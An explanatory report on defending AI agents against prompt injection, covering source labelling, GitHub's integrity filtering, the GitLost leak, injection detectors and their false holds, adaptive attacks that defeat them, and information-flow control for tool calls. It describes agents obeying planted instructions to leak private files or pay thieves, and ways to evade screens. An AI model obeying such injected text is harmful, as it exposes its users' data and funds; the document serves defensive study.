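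In its notice, Tessian didn't report how many messages there were or whether any did harm. Some probably sat unopened over Christmas while their recipients were on holiday. An agent that checks the inbox every few minutes would have read them the day they arrived. Quarantining the originals in January would not have reversed a payment the agent had already made or removed text it had copied into its notes.

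## Labelling content by source when it enters

When an agent copies part of an email into its notes, nobody can tell from the notes alone who wrote those words. The source is available when the application fetches the message from the mail server, so the application should record it then, before any filter or model checks the wording.

Applications usually record where content came from with an integrity label, which shows whether the source is trusted or untrusted. The application has to store the label in its own records, because an outsider who writes the text could also write a "trusted" label into it.

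Starting with the source also makes filtering harder to evade in practice. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub Next, the research group of the code-hosting site GitHub, calls filtering by wording a cat-and-mouse game because attackers can keep rewording their instructions or split them across several fields. Taking over a trusted colleague's account is much harder.

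### One label or several

The accounts agent receives a supplier's email as a single tool result, but different parties control its parts. The company's mail server records the time of receipt and checks the domain in the sender's address. The sender writes the subject and body, and the attachment may come from someone else.

If the application gives the whole email one label, that label has to be the one for the least trusted part, so even the time of receipt becomes untrusted. If the company also blocks any payment that untrusted data has influenced, the agent can't safely pick out "the invoices that came in this week" for payment, because the dates carry the same label as the covering letter.

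With a label for each field, the application can select messages by time of receipt and look up the sender's domain in the list of suppliers while the subject, body and attachment stay untrusted. However, a programmer has to decide who controls every field of every tool, and a wrong decision is a false release. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, an email's "Date" line looks like a system timestamp, but the sender's computer writes it. The sender also chooses the display name and the attachment's filename.

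Even a genuine email address can contain a short instruction, because someone who owns a domain can put up to 64 characters of their choosing before the @ sign. It's safer for the application to compare the address with a list than to show it to the model.

### What an authenticated sender proves

When an email passes authentication, the company knows that a system authorised by the sender's domain sent it, but not whether the contents are trustworthy. A criminal can register a domain, set up authentication correctly and pass every check. A thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox will also pass, and that email will come from the address the accounts department expects. An honest supplier may also forward a document written by someone else.

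The authenticated address is still useful for narrow decisions. For example, the application can refuse to match an invoice to a supplier if the invoice came from another domain. But passing authentication shouldn't change the label on the body or the attachment.

### How GitHub filters by source

GitHub has built labels like these into a product. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public code repository, comment on it, or propose a change to the code, called a pull request. The repository's maintainers decide which changes to merge. In February 2026, GitHub released a preview of Agentic Workflows, which lets maintainers describe a task in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out, for example whenever someone opens an issue. An agent can therefore read an issue written by a stranger.

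GitHub's answer is a feature called integrity filtering. GitHub sets out how it works in its reference documentation:

1. A maintainer chooses a minimum level in the workflow's settings. If nobody chooses one, public repositories get "approved" and private ones get no filter.
2. The agent requests something from GitHub, such as the list of open issues. The request goes through a gateway, a separate program between the agent and GitHub.
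3. The gateway gives each returned item a level, based on the author's relationship to the repository, whether a maintainer has merged the item, and whether the repository is private.
4. It raises or lowers the level for any blocked users, trusted users or labels the maintainers have set.
5. It removes every item below the minimum and passes the rest to the model, which gets a shorter list.
6. It logs each removal with the tool call, the author's name and relationship to the repository, and the reason.

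| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and everything in the main branch, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators; recognised bots; everything in a private repository; pull requests made from within a public repository rather than from an outside copy |
| Unapproved | Items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including items from people with no connection to the repository |

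A minimum of "approved" admits approved and merged items. A minimum of "none" admits everything except items from blocked users.

The gateway uses separate components to attach labels and to compare them. A component called a guard attaches the labels, using rules specific to the data source, such as what counts as a collaborator or a merged commit. A second component compares the labels without interpreting them. GitHub Next points out that adding another source of data then requires only a new guard. For the accounts agent, this would be a mail guard with rules that identify which fields the company's server writes.

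### Raising and lowering an item

Maintainers can make exceptions without changing the minimum. The gateway works through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the item is always removed.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", it drops to none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the item rises to approved, or stays at merged if it was already there.
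4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", the same happens.
5. Otherwise the level stays as it was.

Suppose an outside contractor reports a bug. The report would normally count as unapproved, but agents can see it because the maintainers have put the contractor on the trusted list. If a maintainer later adds a refusal label, agents can no longer see the report, even if it also has an approval label, because the stricter rule applies whenever rules conflict.

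Maintainers can also turn on a feature that treats emoji reactions as votes. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to none. This is convenient, but a collaborator who gives a thumbs-up only to mean "I have this bug too" also approves the text for agents to read.

The gateway checks who added a reaction, but the published rule for approval labels only requires the label to be present. GitHub recommends an agent called Repo Assist, which reads new issues, adds labels and acts as a gate for agents that change code. If Repo Assist were allowed to add the approval label, an outsider could write an issue that persuades it to approve that same issue. Maintainers should let only people add the label.

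A smaller gap affects setup steps that run before the agent starts. A proxy filters what these steps fetch from GitHub, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, and does not check for blocked users or refusal labels. If a setup step saves issues to a file for the agent, the file could contain text that the gateway would have removed.

### Edits after approval

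A maintainer approves the version of an issue they read, but the author can edit it afterwards. GitHub's reference documentation doesn't cover whether an edit cancels the approval. The published rules suggest that it doesn't, because the gateway checks the author and the labels, and labels stay in place after an edit. If so, an attacker could post a useful bug report, wait for somebody to approve it, and then add instructions. It is unclear whether GitHub has a safeguard against this elsewhere.

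New comments are probably safer. The gateway assigns each comment a level based on its author, so a stranger's comment under an approved issue should still get the level "none". But GitHub doesn't specify whether a label on an issue also raises the level of the comments beneath it.

Merged code avoids this weakness because changing a commit creates a new one. For pull requests, GitHub has a setting that cancels reviewers' approvals when the author adds new commits. The gateway could do something similar for issues by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and cancelling the approval whenever the text changes. Until then, a cautious maintainer could copy the approved text into a new issue of their own.

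### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. According to Levi's *GitLost*, the targeted workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. One of the items was a request for the contents of a private file. The agent fetched the file and published it in its reply. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this, but after trying several variations, the researchers got past them by adding one word.

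Levi traces the flaw to the familiar lack of a strict boundary between instructions and untrusted data. The agent also lacked a boundary between private files and public replies. With one, it could have followed the instructions in the issue without leaking anything. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the combination as sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

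Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues and comments. GitHub puts a firewall around the agent, but this is little help when the workflow is supposed to post a comment. Integrity filtering doesn't control leaks between repositories either. GitHub Next explains that the system already attaches confidentiality labels, which show who may read the data, but doesn't yet use them to block anything.

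Sources disagree about how much GitHub is to blame. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, workflows can't read other repositories by default, and a maintainer has to supply a separate access token to allow it. MCP Directory's *GitLost* quotes developers who objected that the researchers had created a broad token themselves and given it to the agent. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the workflow over-permissioned, and adds that Noma attacked only its own repositories. The objection is fair, but a single token for everything is convenient, and some organisations have probably made the same choice, though nobody has published a count.

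### Would filtering have removed the issue?

The filter would probably have blocked the issue if a stranger had posted it, because a stranger's issue is rated "none" and the default minimum for a public repository is "approved". Noma's demonstration doesn't settle whether it would have, however. MCP Directory found an integrity guard in the test workflow's configuration, but the workflow set the minimum level only when it ran, so the configuration doesn't show what the level was. It's also unclear which account posted the issue. If the repository owner's account posted it, the filter would have treated the text as approved and let it through as designed.

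Whether a filter catches untrusted content also depends on how that content enters the context. GitHub's reference documentation describes filtering the results of tool calls, but its security architecture also lists the issue or comment that starts a workflow as an input. If the application placed that issue directly in the prompt, a filter on tool results would miss it. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, says that filtering happens before the application assembles the agent's context, which suggests that GitHub intends to cover both routes.

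Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* suggests that maintainers test their own workflows by posting a harmless, distinctive sentence from an account below the minimum, in a disposable repository with no secrets, and looking for it in the log of removed items. The guide also warns that assigning an issue doesn't make its text trustworthy. This applies to GitLost because the workflow began with an assignment, which a colleague or an automatic rule can make without reading the issue closely.

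A workflow that answers the public has to admit strangers' issues, so the filter can't help. The better protection is to stop its agent from reading private repositories. GitHub has a setting for this, but if maintainers leave it out, the agent may read every repository its token can reach.

GitHub's public response was limited. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, that GitHub hadn't added it, and that the company didn't reply to questions from The Register. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the risky configuration, but doesn't identify the page. MCP Directory had found no code fix when it published its article.

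### Mark of the Web

Windows has labelled downloaded files by source for more than twenty years. When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, it normally attaches a small hidden record called Zone.Identifier, also known as the Mark of the Web. The record contains a number for the zone the file came from, which is 3 for the internet.

The mark makes other programs restrict the file, but it doesn't remove the file or show whether its contents are safe. If the accounts clerk opens a marked invoice in Word, Word displays it in Protected View, a read-only mode in which macros (small programs inside the document) can't run. The clerk can read the invoice and click "Enable Editing" if it seems genuine. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the looser kind of quarantine, in which the agent may read the invoice but the application blocks consequential actions.

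Windows stores the mark beside the file's contents, so a program that creates a new copy has to copy the mark too. The mark is often lost when someone extracts files from an archive. The browser marks the ZIP file it downloads, but each extracted file is new, so the extraction program must mark it as well. The popular archive program 7-Zip added an option to do this only in 2022, and left it off by default.

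Even with the option on, 7-Zip could fail to pass the mark to files extracted from a specially made archive (CVE-2025-0411; Openwall, 2025). 7-Zip's release notes connect the bug to nested archives, where one archive contains another. An attacker could use it to run code on the user's computer if the user opened a malicious file. Peter Girnus of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 1 October 2024, version 24.09 fixed it, and the advisory came out on 19 January 2025.

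Windows treats a file without a mark much like one created on the same computer, so the invoice would have opened without Protected View, and the clerk would have seen no error message. Windows could hardly treat every unmarked file as untrusted, because most files on a computer have never had a mark. The designers of a new agent application have more freedom, and they should treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

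Agents often copy text into notes, spreadsheets and replies, and the label can be lost each time. GitHub's rules, for example, treat everything in a private repository as approved, so if an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private issue, the text rises two trust levels although nobody has vetted it. Copying within an application is easier to control, but labels also have to be kept when the model rewrites text instead of copying it.

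### Useful reports the agent never sees

Someone who has never contributed to a project finds that it crashes on a common type of file, and posts a clear report with a suggested fix. Under the default minimum, the gateway removes the report from every list the agent requests. When a maintainer asks the agent whether anyone has reported a crash this week, the agent says nobody has. The report is still on the public page, but a maintainer who relies on the agent may not look there.

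GitHub lists this among the common failures of its workflows. Maintainers can search the log for removed items and then lower the minimum, trust the author or add an approval label. GitHub Next suggests starting at the approved level and adjusting it after reviewing what the filter removes. This is sensible, but somebody has to keep reading the log, and GitHub's documentation gives no figures for how much useful material the filter removes.

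A maintainer may also tighten the filter to cut costs rather than to improve security. Longer contexts cost more, and GitHub recommends raising the minimum level as one way to shorten them when a workflow exceeds its budget. The workflow then misses more reports.

GitHub's alternative is to give Repo Assist access to more content but fewer permissions. It runs at the `unapproved` level and can label and comment on issues but not change code. The guide says this way "nothing is silently ignored", which doesn't fit its own table of levels. Someone with no prior relationship to the project is at the `none` level, so Repo Assist wouldn't see that person's report either, unless the issue that starts a run bypasses the filter. Only a minimum level of `none` reliably includes newcomers, and GitHub advises against letting an agent at that level make changes directly.

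A filter like this wouldn't work for the accounts agent. Almost every invoice comes from an outsider, so a minimum label of "approved" would hold nearly all of them. The company could put its regular suppliers on a trusted list, but then anything sent from a supplier's hijacked mailbox would also count as trusted. It makes more sense to let the invoice in labelled as untrusted and use that label to limit what the agent can do next.

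## Screening text for hidden instructions before the agent reads it

A screen looks for hidden instructions in each email or attachment a tool returns, before the application adds it to the agent's context. It checks the text itself because a source label can't separate a genuine invoice from one with a planted instruction when both come from outside the company.

### Four kinds of screen

The screen that needs the least computation is a classifier, a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the application holds anything above a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also holds more harmless text. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that their classifier took about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took about eight seconds to do the same job. Many classifiers read only 512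 tokens at a time, roughly a page, so the application has to split longer texts into pieces or the classifier will miss the end.

A second model can also act as a judge, using the user's request and the outside text to check whether the text contains instructions for the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. Including the request should help, because an instruction to schedule a payment is suspicious if the user only wanted a summary of the inbox. A judge costs more to run than a classifier, and an attacker can write instructions for the judge too.

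A stripping filter removes passages that look like instructions and passes the rest of the document to the agent, so a mistake usually does less harm than holding the whole document. But the filter can only remove instructions it recognises, and it may cut something important, such as "Please ignore our previous invoice", which is an ordinary sentence in an accounts department.

Spotlighting is meant to help the model distinguish outside text from the user's instructions. The application marks untrusted passages with delimiters or simple transformations, as Munirathinam (2026) describes in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, and gives the model the whole document without trying to detect attacks. However, models judge the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, so they may still mistake outside text for the user's instructions if it is worded like them.

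### Rebuilding a document without its active parts

Some mail gateways rebuild attached files instead of checking whether they are malicious. The gateway copies the text, images and layout of a Word document or PDF into a new file and leaves out all macros, scripts and embedded programs. This works because the file format defines where the active parts are, and someone reading an invoice rarely needs them.

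Ordinary text has no separate active part to leave out. An invoice is itself an instruction to pay.

A gateway can still remove text that a human reader wouldn't see. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report that about 70% of the planted instructions they found in web pages were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information sent ahead of a page). Removing hidden text would also have eliminated the invisible instructions in the fake $88,000 invoices.

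The gateway has to delete the hidden words themselves, not just the formatting that hides them. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing injections, the models complied up to 8% of the time with plain-text pages, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time with pages that kept their structure. Converting a page to plain text without deleting the hidden words therefore makes an attack more likely to work. It may also make the attack harder to detect. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of detection on web pages, the share of attacks caught fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when the pages were in Markdown, a simplified text format, even though the full injection remained.

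### MELON, a trial run for text

The nearest equivalent to detonating a file is to let a model read the text and see which tool calls it requests. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, do this by running the agent a second time without the user's request. The idea is that a hijacked agent will request the attacker's tool call whatever the user wanted. For the accounts agent, it works like this:

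1. The agent reads a supplier's email and requests a tool call, such as sending last month's correspondence to an outside address. The application doesn't run the call yet.
2. The application gives the same model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one: summarise this content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The application records any tool calls the model requests in this masked run, without executing them, and adds them to a list from earlier steps.
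4. It compares the agent's call with the list and stops the agent if it finds a close match.

If the model tries to send the correspondence in both runs, the instruction probably came from the email, because the masked run didn't include the user's request.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, MELON cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 51% to 1%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell from 80% to 68%.

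MELON also wrongly stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks rather than errors. That is reasonable for an unknown web page, but paying invoices also means following outside instructions. A genuine request for $2,000 could easily produce the same payment call in both runs, so MELON might hold invoices the company wants to pay.

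The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. About 73% of these worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it couldn't catch them.

A clean trial run is weaker evidence of safety for a text than for a program. Programs can behave differently in a sandbox too, but the computer still executes the same code. A text's effect depends on the model, the user's request and everything else in the context, and MELON deliberately changes the request in its trial run. A text can also do harm without causing an unexpected action. If an invoice contains a thief's account number, the agent can make the payment the user requested and send the money to the thief.

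A model may recognise an attack when asked about it and still obey it while working. In *BrowseSafe++*, 15 models had to detect injections in one test and carry out tasks on the affected pages in another. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model also flagged it as an attack in the detection test. This supports having a separate screening step. It also means that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later.

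### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Early classifiers relied heavily on individual words. Li and Liu measured this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of them, and a popular detector from the security company ProtectAI flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3, a more general safety model from Meta, flagged almost none but caught only 28% of real attacks in the same study.

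Li and Liu then trained their own detector, now called PIGuard. They fed a first version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it mistook for attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. It wrongly flagged 13% of NotInject and caught 77% of attacks. This was a big improvement, but NotInject consists of single sentences, and an agent mostly reads records, lists and long documents.

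In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents receive. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, both list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a model or any attack, so every result was known to be harmless, then ran them again with planted attacks. A third test set, BIPIA, contains attacks inside emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

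Some of the results appear below. The false-hold figures come from AgentDojo, with each detector at its default threshold. To measure attacks caught, Liu adjusted the threshold for each test set so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | Attacks caught in τ-bench | Attacks caught in BIPIA |
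|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result that only confirmed a password update. The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of results flagged because a task usually involves several tool results, and one false alarm stops the whole task.

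PIGuard's excellent score on BIPIA is misleading because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu left out the attacks it had trained on, but the remaining ones came from the same generator and were in the same kinds of documents. Training on an attack's text didn't help PIGuard detect it in τ-bench, where the surrounding text was unfamiliar. It caught 52% of attacks whose text was in its training data and 56% of the others. As far as Liu could tell, Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the test attacks, but it did include tool results with planted instructions. A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on its own agent's tool results. Measuring false holds this way takes fairly little effort because it doesn't require any attacks.

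Two general-purpose models acting as judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, fewer than the best classifiers. Both were small models by 2026 standards. *BrowseSafe++* tested much stronger models on web pages. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 flagged between 19% and 28% of harmless pages, while Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks.

Security documents are especially hard to screen because they quote attacks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the harmless tool results in Liu's study, but it flagged 21% of 2,386 harmless security documents in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026). In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. At every threshold that kept overall accuracy high, their detectors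 flagged at least 23% of these prompts on average. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday traffic. Still, the company's security team could expect many more false holds than its accounts department with the same screen.

### Attackers who adapt

All these catch rates were measured on fixed attacks that weren't written to beat a particular detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and the defences they tested covered both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Most of the original studies of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

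The automated attacks all worked by trial and error. A program proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and used them to produce new ones. For AgentDojo, a language model wrote the new versions, with up to 800 tries per scenario. When the target was a detector, the attacker could also see its confidence score. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. These are the results for AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

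| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

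Spotlighting did not reduce the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, but it gave almost no protection. PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The attacks on MELON succeeded with wording that took effect in the real run but not in the masked one, much as some malware stays inactive in a sandbox.

The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. Prompt Guard made no difference. A screen can therefore add some protection to a model that is already fairly resistant.

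The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of attempts got past MELON, compared with 11.1% with no defence. These individual rates greatly understate the danger from a determined group, which needs to succeed only once.

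Several of these detectors are available for anyone to download. A thief who couldn't get 800 scored tries by emailing a company can therefore practise on a copy and send the company only the email that works. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem, but they still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Later results are mixed. Munirathinam tested a detector that caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted and none afterwards. Another detector's detection rate also fell from 100% to zero, but a combination of several detectors caught all 20 of the attacks that it had missed. This is weak support for combining detectors, because the sample was small and the attacker had targeted only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found that none was at once trustworthy, useful and fast.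 An attack that passes the screen is now less likely to work because agents' models have become more resistant since 2025.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a filter catching 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. This is convincing for targeted theft, but less so for the crude attacks Google found on the public web, many of which looked like pranks or experiments by website owners. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. A simple filter could remove most of these injections, although targeted theft is a greater threat to an accounts department.

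### How many held documents are malicious

Suppose a company screens 100,000 documents, of which 100 (0.1%) are malicious. The screen catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- It catches 95 malicious documents and misses 5.
- It wrongly holds 1% of the 99,900 harmless documents, which is 999.
- It holds 1,094 documents in total, of which 95, or 8.7%, are malicious.

More generally, if *p* is the share of documents that are malicious, *c* the share of malicious documents the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless documents it flags, the malicious share of held documents is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When malicious documents are rare, this share depends far more on *f* than on *c*. Catching all 100 malicious documents would raise it from 8.7% to only 9.1%, but cutting *f* to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

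The 0.1% is an assumption, and the measured rate on the web is much lower. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million. At that rate, 100,000 pages would contain 0.8 affected pages on average, and the same screen would wrongly hold about 1,000 harmless ones. About one held page in 1,300 would contain an injection. For half of the held pages to contain an injection, the screen would have to flag fewer than eight harmless pages per million.

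Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and found 20,350 matching pages. Of these, 48% contained real attacks, because the search flagged only about nine harmless pages per million. It could not find attacks that used none of the phrases, and nobody knows how many it missed. Google used a similar search and found that most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. It then had its Gemini model sort the matches and people check the results.

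Eight per million is a poor estimate of the danger to an agent. It leaves out attacks with unfamiliar wording, but it includes instructions in HTTP headers, which many agents never read, and defensive instructions, such as requests not to train AI on a page. The rate may also be rising, since Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Business email is probably quite different from the web because criminals choose whom to write to, but no comparable rate seems to have been published for email or for agents' tool results.

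### What to do with the verdict

A screen can remove common, repetitive attacks before they take up an analyst's time or reach a model that might obey them. It can also alert analysts to a possible campaign, such as when the same odd sentence appears in messages from ten unrelated senders. A single flagged invoice is probably harmless, and ten from one supplier may only mean that the supplier's standard footer triggers the classifier.

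A pass is harder to use as grounds for letting the agent act freely on a document. In the example with 100 malicious documents, screening reduces the malicious share from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000 of those that pass, but only if attackers send the same kinds of text as in the test. If they adapt and get past the screen 90% of the time, about one passed document in 1,100 is malicious, which is hardly better than with no screen. The attackers who adapt are also likely to be the ones who do the most damage.

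The application can therefore add restrictions to text that the screening flags, but it shouldn't remove any from text that passes. An invoice that passes, for example, should keep its untrusted label and every limit that comes with it.

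## Tracking untrusted influence and checking each action

An untrusted label on the invoice does little to restrict the agent unless the application also applies the label to whatever the agent derives from the invoice. Information-flow control does this by working out a label for each new piece of data, and it checks the labels before an action runs. Programmers have long used it in ordinary software, but it is harder to use with agents because the application can't easily tell which parts of the context the model used.

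### Labels and the join rule

In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join (written ⊔). The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels.

The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Untrusted is the more restrictive label, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data (T ⊔ U = U). Confidentiality works the same way, and anything derived from both public and secret data is secret. An agent needs both kinds of label, so each item carries one of each. If the agent combines a web page (untrusted, public) with a payroll file (trusted, secret), the result is untrusted and secret.

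"Secret" is too crude for business email, because supplier A may read its own invoice but not supplier B's. A confidentiality label can instead list everyone allowed to read the data, and the join is then the set of people on both lists. Costa and colleagues give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

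Only B and C may read text derived from both documents. A can't, because the text might reveal something from the second document. For integrity, a label can list everyone who might have written the data. The join then combines the lists, because anyone on either list could have influenced the result.

### The tracked loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop. For the accounts agent, their basic version works like this:

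1. The application labels the user's request trusted and public, and the context starts with that label.
2. When a tool returns a result, the application labels it with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the data the tool read. The supplier's email comes back untrusted.
3. The application adds the email to the context and joins the email's label to the context's label. The whole context is now untrusted.
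4. The model proposes the next call. The choice of tool and every argument get the context's label.
5. The application checks these labels against a policy. It runs the call if the policy permits it and otherwise stops the agent.

The application also labels any data that a tool writes. If the agent saves part of the invoice in a note, the note is untrusted too, and is still untrusted when the agent reads it a week later.

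The model can't alter the labels or the check, so even if a planted instruction leads it to propose a payment, the application still treats the context as untrusted. A screen, by contrast, has to recognise the instruction as an attack to stop it.

### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

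**Trusted action.** Suppose the model proposes a call to tool *f*, whose label is ℓ(*f*), with arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. If the call is consequential, the application runs it only if the integrity part of

ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

is T. In words, nothing untrusted may have influenced the choice of action or its details.

Before a call sends data, the application checks that every recipient is already allowed to read everything the data came from. It runs the call only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

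Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted-action rule to consequential calls in general, but let a call that sends data pass if it meets either rule. A user can then deliberately send a confidential file to an auditor, as long as the agent hasn't read anything untrusted. With this arrangement, the accounts agent's morning might go as follows:

| What happens | Trust label of the context | Who may read everything in the context | Result |
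|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoices | Trusted | Everyone | The agent starts work |
| The agent reads supplier A's invoice | Untrusted | Clerk, manager, supplier A | Reading needs no check |
| It proposes a confirmation email to supplier A | Untrusted | Clerk, manager, supplier A | Allowed by permitted flow |
| It reads supplier B's invoice | Untrusted | Clerk, manager | Reading needs no check |
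| It proposes another email to supplier A | Untrusted | Clerk, manager | Refused by both rules |
| It obeys a planted line and proposes sending last month's correspondence to a stranger | Untrusted | Clerk, manager | Refused by both rules |
| It proposes paying supplier A | Untrusted | Clerk, manager | Refused by trusted action |

Refusing to send the correspondence is what the company wants. The permitted-flow rule would also have stopped EchoLeak if Copilot's application had treated the web request as a way of sending data. But this rule alone wouldn't stop a payment to a thief, because a payment needn't reveal anything confidential.

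The trusted-action rule stops the thief's payment, but it also stops every genuine one, because the agent can't pay an invoice without reading it. The second email to supplier A is also wrongly held if it mentions only A's own invoice. The rules are safe here, but on their own they prevent the agent from doing its main job.

### What the checks guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that the tracked loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of actions on the company's stored data. If two versions of the data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secret entries, explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) to have identical public entries. The actions therefore can't copy a secret, or anything computed from it, to a place where outsiders can see it.

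The guarantee covers explicit flows, in which the data itself moves, but not implicit flows, in which somebody learns about the data from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent reads a confidential bank balance and opens a supplier's web page only if the balance is high enough. If the company counts opening a page as harmless reading, the supplier can learn something about the balance from its visitor log.

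One visit reveals little, but an attacker may be able to learn more by repeating it. A planted instruction could tell the agent to spell out a password by opening one of 26 pages for each letter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal theory of information flow in agents, warns that a defense that ignores such flows is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. That description fits language models, which can turn any text they read into a decision.

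Noninterference is a stronger property that also rules out implicit flows. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent might have read a secret. *SPA* (2026) uses an intermediate approach for agents that write a plan before acting. Each step has a label *pc* for the conditions under which it runs, and the application checks the join of *pc* with the labels of the step's inputs:

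λ(step) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ)

If the agent pays the landlord only when an email contains the word "urgent", the payment is untrusted even if the amount and account come from the company's own records. Marking such actions as untrusted catches more implicit flows but also holds more legitimate actions.

In the basic tracked loop, the trusted-action rule already catches outside text that changes which tool the agent picks, because the choice of tool has a label too. But an application can't check an action that the agent never proposes. For example, a planted line could persuade the agent to skip a competitor's invoice without breaking either rule.

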